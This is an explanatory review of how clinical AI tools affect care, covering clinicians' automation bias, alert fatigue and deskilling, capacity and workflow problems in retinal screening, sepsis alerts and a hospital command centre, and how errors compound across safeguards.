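In experiments on automation bias, researchers give clinicians some wrong advice and measure how often they follow it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave its own rating. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

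Clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps. The researchers deliberately biased other models, for example by training one to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Those models cut accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps gave no significant protection. Some heatmaps plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but to benefit from them a clinician had to recognise what was highlighted and realise that it was no evidence of pneumonia.

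Later experiments have examined whether experience protects clinicians from being misled by wrong outputs. In Kim and colleagues' study, each radiologist read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained at least one false mark. In an earlier experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion with advice from what they believed was a new AI product.

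| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: advice right | Mammograms rated correctly: advice wrong | False aneurysm marks: same spot rated "certainly" normal without AI | False aneurysm marks: rated "certainly" normal with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The aneurysm result for very experienced readers is encouraging but comes from only three people. Both teams encouraged trust by starting with correct advice, with ten suggestions in the mammography experiment and five marks in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Wrong advice was then common (12 of the other 40 mammograms and half of the brain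 scans), so neither experiment shows how often automation bias causes mistakes in ordinary work.

The aneurysm software also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But when the software falsely marked a spot, they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times out of 30, compared with 9 times for the same spots without the software. Readers at every level worked faster with it. A second aneurysm study, *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), found no significant gain in sensitivity and longer reading times for both junior and senior radiologists.

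Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to a randomly chosen subset of the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and after statistical adjustment the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones.

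The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 38.8% of consultations without the advice on screen and 55.8% with it. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better measure of automation bias than the 55.8%, which includes mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The difference was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the advice caused any additional mistakes.

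Several features of the study limit what a clinic can conclude from it. The cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and the assistant used versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The team's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another randomised study, in which doctors did show significant automation bias towards wrong advice from a language model.

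None of these experiments treated patients on the basis of the wrong answers, but errors from an older kind of automation have affected treatment. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were given unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

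### Prompts that lose their effect

Clinicians tend to respond less to alerts as the number of alerts grows. This is called alert fatigue, and it affects the first step, noticing. Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

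*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by where each fell in the endoscopist's day.

| | First three procedures | Fourth to seventh procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate with AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Detection rate without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The software's advantage of about ten points had disappeared by the fourth procedure. Ordinary tiredness does not explain this well, because detection without AI stayed level. Huang and colleagues suggest that endoscopists had become less responsive to the prompts, but they inferred this from the detection rates and did not measure responses to individual prompts. Patients seen later may also have differed from those seen earlier.

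An earlier trial, reported in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, found almost the opposite. The detection rate fell from 13.7% in early sessions to 5.7% in late ones without AI, but hardly changed with it (23.0% to 22.1%). Endoscopists in that trial found far fewer adenomas to begin with than those in Montreal, so the software may have made up for lapses that were less common in Montreal. Whether AI helps a tired endoscopist or adds to the fatigue probably depends on the endoscopist, the schedule and the number of false prompts.

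The number of false prompts seems to matter. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) evaluated two polyp detectors in 3,047 patients in Seoul. Each detector had found every polyp when the researchers tested it alone, so a hospital comparing only sensitivity would have had no reason to prefer either. Their false-positive rates, however, were 3.2% for the first and 0.6% for the second. Endoscopists found adenomas in 44.3% of patients without AI, 43.4% with the first detector, and 50.4% with the second. With the first detector, they also removed more tissue that proved not to be a true lesion.

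The first detector also produced ten times as many false marks that stayed on the screen for between a tenth of a second and a second, which is long enough to catch an endoscopist's eye. Chung and colleagues think the number of these marks may matter more than the total number of false marks, since people are unlikely to notice shorter ones.

Fatigue does not necessarily cancel the benefit of the software. The VHA installed it at randomly chosen hospitals and clinics. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) compared about 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the installation. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. The colonoscopies took place on ordinary working days, so these results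 include any effect of fatigue. The study did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

### Whether routine AI use erodes skill

An endoscopist who relies on AI prompts may become worse at finding adenomas without them. This would matter even when the software was on, because a doctor needs the same skill to recognise a false mark or spot a polyp the software missed.

The main evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which Zhou reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for an average of 28 years. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. After adjustment for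 differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower afterwards.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, lists several weaknesses in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. It is unclear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were chosen purely by chance. The two groups differed in sex and sedation use, so they may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The study did not report how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly.

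The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same centres achieved before they had AI. This makes the result harder to interpret. Endoscopists may have lost skill that the software only partly replaced, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection with and without AI even if no skill was lost.

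Other studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection (2025)* followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 patients, detection without AI did not fall, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, also cites a prospective trial in which endoscopists' skill did not change. On this evidence, a loss of skill is possible but unproven, and a drop of six points within three months looks more like an outlier than a typical effect.

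Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in their control groups had already lost some skill from using it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The VHA study largely avoids this problem because it compared each group of sites with its own earlier results. It still found a benefit, though a smaller one.

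Some doctors object to the term "deskilling". Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning each frame might put more into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities staff need when the software is missing or wrong. Nobody has shown that the Polish endoscopists redirected their effort like this. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

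### The clinician in the loop

Regulators and developers often rely on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, from November 2026, distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether to use it. With a human on the loop, the tool acts first, and staff review some of its actions or take over cases it refers to them.

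*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) calls clinician review of AI outputs a flawed solution. In its example, a specialist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and taking the blame if the tool was right. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this kind of review. The paper argues that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already lack time and often cannot see how a tool reached its answer.

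Legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan argues that oversight depends too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In *Who's really in the loop*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call the arrangement "symbolic reassurance", partly because a lone reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. For example, a doctor looking at one patient's score from the algorithm that used cost as a sign of illness could not have detected its racial bias.

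Checking AI outputs can take more time than people expect. A doctor who receives 40 outputs in a shift and needs three minutes to check each one properly would spend two hours checking. If one output in 100 is wrong, she will find an error about once every two and a half shifts, and will probably start to check less carefully. A more accurate model could make this worse. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* cites research linking automation bias to consistently high model accuracy, so clinicians may be least likely to catch the errors that remain in a very good tool.

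Other critics want to repair human oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which sets four conditions for oversight to protect patients. Clinicians must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, be allowed to challenge its advice, and be able to intervene when it fails. The thyroid specialist would need to know how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer, have a few minutes to look again, and be able to decline the biopsy without asking permission. She would also need a way to stop the flag from automatically triggering a referral.

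The EU's AI Act requires high-risk tools to have oversight features such as pause or override controls, and requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to qualified people, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* explains. However, these measures do not give clinicians more time to check outputs. Time is also the most expensive part of oversight for a hospital, because the savings that justified buying a tool may disappear if staff check every output thoroughly.

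A hospital can check whether it meets the four conditions before relying on a clinician's review, though nobody has yet shown that meeting them prevents harm. If it cannot meet them, it should assume that the clinician will miss some errors, and it should add another safeguard.

### When clinicians and AI do better together

Clinicians do reject bad advice, sometimes most of it. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed by the AI's false marks, and in the Kenyan clinics about two in five harmful recommendations never reached the final notes. In an experiment on reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost only 4.8 when it was wrong, though students lost 9.6.

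Whether a tool helps on average depends partly on how often it is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 points with the ordinary model without heatmaps and fell 11.3 points with a biased one. If a share q of cases received biased advice, average accuracy would change by 2.9(1 − q) − 11.3q points. The tool would therefore lower average accuracy if q exceeded 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. By the same calculation, the AI in the X-ray experiment would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases (13.4/18.2) to cancel its benefit.

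The two results differ too much for either to serve as a general rule. The calculation also assumes that clinicians respond the same way no matter how often a tool is wrong, and that a diagnosis gained matters as much as one lost. A hospital could repeat the calculation with its own figures and give more weight to the mistakes that matter most.

Doctors working with language models have had mixed results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis that found potential benefits that varied with the task and substantial uncertainty across outcomes. Cusacovich and colleagues describe a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. They also describe a later trial that found a modest improvement in decisions about care. Doctors in the first trial evidently failed to use much of what the model could offer,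 which is the reverse of automation bias and can also harm patients.

A clinician can also affect how good the AI's output is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients using ultrasound and an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators because they chose different views and settings. Their biopsy decisions were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 69.2% afterwards. These figures are rough because the experiment included only five patients.

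### What might help at the point of decision

Reducing false alarms has the most direct support, from Chung and colleagues' comparison of two detectors in real patients. Hospitals can do this through their choice of product, without asking staff to be more vigilant. The comparison is not proof, because the detectors may have differed in other ways.

A tool can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which withholding some recommendations reduced automation bias. The method depends on identifying doubtful cases, and a model that had learned to associate old age with pneumonia might assign high confidence to the cases it got wrong. Clinicians could also take the absence of advice to mean that nothing was wrong, which would replace errors of commission with errors of omission. Displaying "no advice for this case" would reduce that risk.

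Another proposal is to ask clinicians for their own view before showing them the AI's. The thyroid review recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. This measures automation bias better than it prevents it. Participants in the X-ray experiment gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and some still switched to a wrong answer. They might have switched more often if they hadn't given their own diagnosis first, but testing this would require a comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

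Interfaces are often changed to include explanations of a model's output, but the evidence that these help is mixed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led people to think for longer when they disagreed with a model, which may reduce overreliance. It also cites research in which explanations made people too confident in a wrong answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' much larger experiment, heatmap explanations failed to protect clinicians, so a hospital should not count explanations as a safeguard until it has tested them with wrong outputs.

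Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent evidence that doctors may gain more from language models after structured teaching about AI, which gives training some indirect support. Practice on wrong outputs would be especially worth testing, because the aneurysm and mammography researchers built up trust by showing only correct ones. To preserve unaided skill, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Nobody has tested whether these periods preserve skill or how much practice an endoscopist would need. The records would be useful in any case, since a hospital that measures only performance with AI would not notice its staff getting worse without it.

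## How workflow, capacity and management turn outputs into delay or harm

When a doctor accepts a correct AI output, the patient benefits only once someone acts on it. The clinic the doctor refers the patient to may have no free appointments. An alert may reach several people, each of whom expects another to respond. A camera may take pictures that the software cannot read. Managers may have bought the tool without local validation and found that it flags more patients than staff can see. A tool can also save time for one group but create work for another. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that triage can reduce the alerts doctors receive while moving the work elsewhere.

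Researchers have studied such problems in an eye-screening project in Thailand, a sepsis alarm in American hospitals and a command centre in an English hospital. Limited capacity plays a part in all three, and a simple calculation shows why it matters so much.

### Why a few extra referrals can cause a long wait

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a patient spends in the system, from referral to the end of the appointment, is 1/(capacity − demand). Suppose a clinic has 50 slots a week and receives 45 referrals. The average time is 1/(50 − 45), or 0.2 weeks. The hospital then introduces an AI tool that adds four referrals a week, all for patients who need to be seen. The average time rises to 1/(50 − 49), or 1 week, which is five times as long, after a 9% increase in referrals.

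| Referrals a week | Share of slots used | Average time in the system | Average number of patients in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 weeks | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 weeks | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 weeks | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 week | 49 |
| 50 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The rise is so steep because a clinic cannot save empty slots from a quiet week for a busy one. A clinic with five spare slots a week soon clears a backlog, but a clinic with only one takes far longer and may face another busy week before the backlog is cleared.

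The formula assumes that referrals arrive at random around a steady average, that the clinic sees patients one at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that appointment lengths vary widely, with many short appointments and a few very long ones. If every appointment took the same time, the averages would be about 0.11 and 0.51 weeks, still a more than fourfold rise. Real clinics have several doctors, let urgent cases jump the queue and add sessions when waits grow, so the formula cannot forecast the wait at any particular hospital. It also gives a long-run average, but a queue this close to capacity takes months to build up, so a review a few weeks after the tool's launch could easily find nothing wrong.

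Four more slots a week would bring the average wait back to 0.2 weeks. The hospital could instead raise the tool's threshold, but the tool would then miss some patients who need an appointment. If the hospital does neither, everyone waits longer, including patients the tool never assessed.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. When Google brought its screening software to Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

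Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, partly because of the poor lighting described earlier. Under the original rules, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. The software also had to upload each image, which caused delays at several clinics with slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

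In these clinics, rejecting a poor image meant that the patient had to travel and a specialist had to see them, although rejection is a sensible way to avoid unreliable results. The team changed the rule during the project. According to Google's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside patients' records before anyone decided on a referral. The account reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

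*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of the software in the national screening programme, covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight.

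That share would be hard to manage nationally. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. At the same referral rate, that would mean about 850,000 referrals a year, or about 80 a week for each of the 200 retinal specialists. Other eye doctors could see many of these patients, and the study's patients may not be typical. Still, even with software that reads images in minutes, the country would have too few people to examine and treat the patients referred.

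Later projects have met similar difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary on the prospective study, says that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still lack validated solutions. In the United States, Temple University's health system put AI retinal screening into primary care clinics. The Hospitalist reports that many images were unusable and that photographers needed continued monitoring as well as initial training. *From hype to real world clinical value* (2026), a review of AI in eye care, treats retinal screening as a model of how to bring AI into practice, but says that implementation, payment and adoption now hold it back.

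The Thai clinics' problems should also be weighed against the delays that came before the software. Beede and colleagues found that nurses had often saved up several weeks' worth of normal-looking images before emailing them to a specialist, who typically replied one to two weeks later. With the software, a patient whose image was readable could learn the result during the visit. Doctors also tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and some nurses hoped the software would support those readings.

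### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records to hospitals, released a model that uses data in those records to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, but independent tests then gave poorer results than the company's own. Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known of these tests, on hospital inpatients, in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from Houston, gives the earlier findings for inpatients as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the standard alert threshold. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67, correctly flag 33 and wrongly flag about 240 patients without it.

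One likely reason for the gap between the tests is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the alert warns her of the sepsis she already suspects. A retrospective test can count this alert as a successful prediction even though it does not help the patient.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first large independent test and followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the study set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

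| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

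The AUCs largely agree with Epic's figures, but they are a poor guide to the workload. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because fewer of its patients developed sepsis. The thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and testing the model at Emory would not have revealed this.

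The last row shows another way a hospital's routines affect the model. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Faster blood tests might raise that share without changing the model.

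The way a study counts successes can also lead a hospital to expect far fewer false alerts than its staff will face. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study at Tufts, evaluated a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for several days has hundreds of chances to cross the alert threshold. The study found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when it counted every prediction. On the second measure, staff would face about 24 false alerts for each true one.

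Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues estimated that blocking further alerts for eight hours after the first would cut the total substantially, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. The model's warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so staff had time to act if they could pick out the true alerts. The study did not examine whether the model reduced deaths.

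### A command centre in Bradford

Some hospitals try to deal with capacity directly through a command centre, where staff who manage beds, transfers and discharges sit in one room and watch data from the whole hospital. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened one in November 2019. Up to 30 people work there, facing eight large screens with separate displays, called tiles, for free beds, deteriorating patients and patients on the wrong ward. The software behind such centres is often called AI, although some of its alerts may come from simple rules.

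*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) draws on 72 hours of observation at the centre, interviews with 15 staff there and four at a comparison hospital in Huddersfield, and an analysis of records from January 2018 to August 2021. Staff felt they had better control of the hospital. Before the centre opened, the coordinators who managed beds had sat in the emergency department, so colleagues with a problem in surgery did not think to ask them. Once it opened, everyone knew where to go for help. During the pandemic, centre staff could see a patient's COVID-19 result as soon as the laboratory had it, possibly before the patient's own team did.

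The accuracy of the screens depended on the records behind them. Some of the data lagged, so staff kept phoning wards to ask how many beds were free. At one meeting, a senior clinician pointed out that 24 patients had passed their expected discharge date and 62 had no date, so the capacity display could not be accurate. In another case, nurses had found a quick way to record transfers that did not trigger the software's transfer message, so the bed display was wrong until managers retrained them.

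The centre also changed who had authority over a ward. Its staff went to the emergency department when a patient had been there for two and a half hours without a plan, which one of them said upset everybody because it felt like "stepping on their toes". Ward staff felt watched. A ward that promptly recorded an empty bed was soon sent a new patient, and interviewees suggested that some wards delayed updating their records for this reason. This eases the pressure on one ward for an hour or two, but it makes the central display less accurate and gives the centre more reason to check up on everyone.

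Johnson and colleagues could not show that patients benefited. When they treated the technology alone as the intervention, they found no significant difference in patient safety or patient flow, and the quality of the data had mostly got worse. Deaths and readmissions fell at Bradford, but the researchers warn against crediting the centre. The pandemic began a few months after it opened and disrupted everything they were measuring. Staff from Huddersfield had also visited Bradford and copied parts of the idea, which spoiled the comparison. The study therefore cannot show that the centre failed either. Staff thought the benefits came from how they had adapted to the technology.

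Other reports are more positive, but their evidence is weaker. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* mentions a 46% improvement in transfers to Johns Hopkins Hospital from other hospitals, but notes that such early reports did not come from systematic studies. A favourable review, *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, reports that the average stay in a New York emergency department fell from 6.69 to 4.75 hours after the department introduced a new information system. That system was smaller than a command centre, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

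### Pressure to buy quickly and save early

Managers, who are also under pressure, decide whether a tool comes with the staff, equipment and testing it needs. *Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that senior clinicians at large American health systems think investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline. *AI regrets?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that early buyers often ended up with redundant or ineffective tools. Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, said his organisation had pursued interesting ideas before fully defining the problem it wanted to solve.

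Suppliers also promise quick savings. In *AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say* (Becker's Hospital Review), David Whitling of Boulder Community Health in Colorado says his hospital's data show only modest time savings, probably because clinicians spend the time they gain on other work for patients. This may well be good for patients, but it does not free up money, so a budget that already counts on those savings will fall short.

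Suppose a hospital expects an AI scribe to save each of 16 doctors 30 minutes a day, so it adds eight hours of appointments a day. If the scribe saves only ten minutes each, the doctors gain a total of 2 hours 40 minutes and have to make up the other 5 hours 20 minutes. Checking the scribe's notes is one of the easier things to cut. Becker's Hospital Review's *The hidden cost of AI for hospitals* lists workflow changes, training, accuracy problems and evaluation among the costs that hospitals can overlook, and quotes a warning against presenting future returns as if they had already been achieved.

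These accounts come from executives speaking to a trade publication. They are good evidence that the pressures exist, but they do not show how often patients suffer as a result.

Hospitals have traditionally let departments choose their own technology, since each knows its own needs best. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warn that buying AI this way can leave nobody with a view of the risks across the whole organisation. For example, if two departments each bought a tool that sent two more patients a week to the clinic with 50 slots, each could calculate that the average time would rise from 0.2 weeks to 0.33. With both tools in use, it would rise to a full week.

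One response is for hospitals to buy AI tools together. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* describes how NHS England began funding 12 networks, covering 66 NHS trusts, in 2023 to introduce AI for chest diagnosis. Hospitals in a network can share the work of choosing a product, but each still needs local validation and enough clinic capacity to handle the referrals.

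Paige Nong and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis of a national survey, found that 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Wong and colleagues cite the same analysis when they say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without internal validation. A hospital can also say it tests its models without having tested them thoroughly or acted on the results. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some organisations still using the first version may have found that it worked well enough for their patients, but the published tests gave them good reason to check.

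### When a better model or a better workflow helps

The software largely causes some failures that people blame on workflow. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study replaced the first Epic model with the second, they did not change how staff handled the alerts. At the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. The second model removed a large share of the false alarms without new staff. Training nurses to answer the first model's alerts faster would not have reduced their number.

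Better workflow can also make a tool more useful. Staff at Duke University's hospital had learned to dismiss a simple pop-up warning for sepsis. Its replacement, an AI system called Sepsis Watch, sent more selective alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who then informed the doctors (Wired, *AI Can Help Patients*). This made a specific group responsible for responding. Sandhu (2020) interviewed 15 of the emergency doctors and rapid response nurses involved to learn what affected how well the system fitted into their work.

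Passing an alert through another person has its own risk, because the alert may arrive as an order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse in Nevada who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, responded by telling him to move the patient to a room at once. If a nurse in that position thinks the alert is wrong, he has to question a senior colleague as well as a computer.

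The strongest evidence that an alert combined with a well-designed response can help patients comes from a randomised trial in an emergency department, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. For a random half of the patients with a sepsis warning, the hospital showed the warning to clinicians and notified a pharmacist, who could help get antibiotics ready. These patients received antibiotics sooner than patients whose warnings stayed hidden, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Because the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing every warning to clinicians and notifying a pharmacist about only some of them.

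## How failures combine, and a chain measured from end to end

Adding a person to a workflow, as the sepsis trial did with its pharmacist, can also give a hospital another chance to catch a wrong output. Most hospitals rely on several such checks in a row. How well these protect patients depends on how often each one catches errors and whether they tend to miss the same ones. Researchers have studied most of the chain, from the AI's output to the patient's health two weeks later, for one tool, an AI adviser in Kenyan primary care clinics.

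### Multiplying the misses

The number of errors that reach patients is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the chance that each safeguard misses them. With three safeguards:

errors reaching patients = W × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

W is the number of wrong outputs, and m₁ is the share of them that the first safeguard misses. Each later term is a share of only the errors that got past all the earlier safeguards, so m₃ is the share that the third safeguard misses out of the errors that got past the first two.

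Suppose a dosing tool recommends 1,000 wrong doses in a year. The interface blocks doses outside a set range, which catches half of the errors. The clinician catches 80% of the rest, and the pharmacist catches 90% of what remains. Then staff come to rely on the tool. The clinician checks less carefully because of automation bias, and the pharmacist assumes that a dose is right if the software and the clinician have both accepted it. The clinician's catch rate falls to 50% and the pharmacist's to 60%.

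| | Errors left before staff rely on the tool | Errors left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the interface check | 500 | 500 |
| After the clinician | 100 | 250 |
| After the pharmacist | 10 | 100 |

Ten times as many errors now reach patients, although the model is the same and every safeguard still catches at least half of the errors that get to it. If a new version of the model made half as many errors and staff relied on it to the same degree, 50 would still reach patients. To get back to ten by improving the model alone, its developers would have to eliminate 900 of the 1,000 wrong outputs.

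### Why safeguards miss the same errors

Hospitals rarely know m₂ and m₃. They can test each safeguard separately and multiply the results, but this works only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely.

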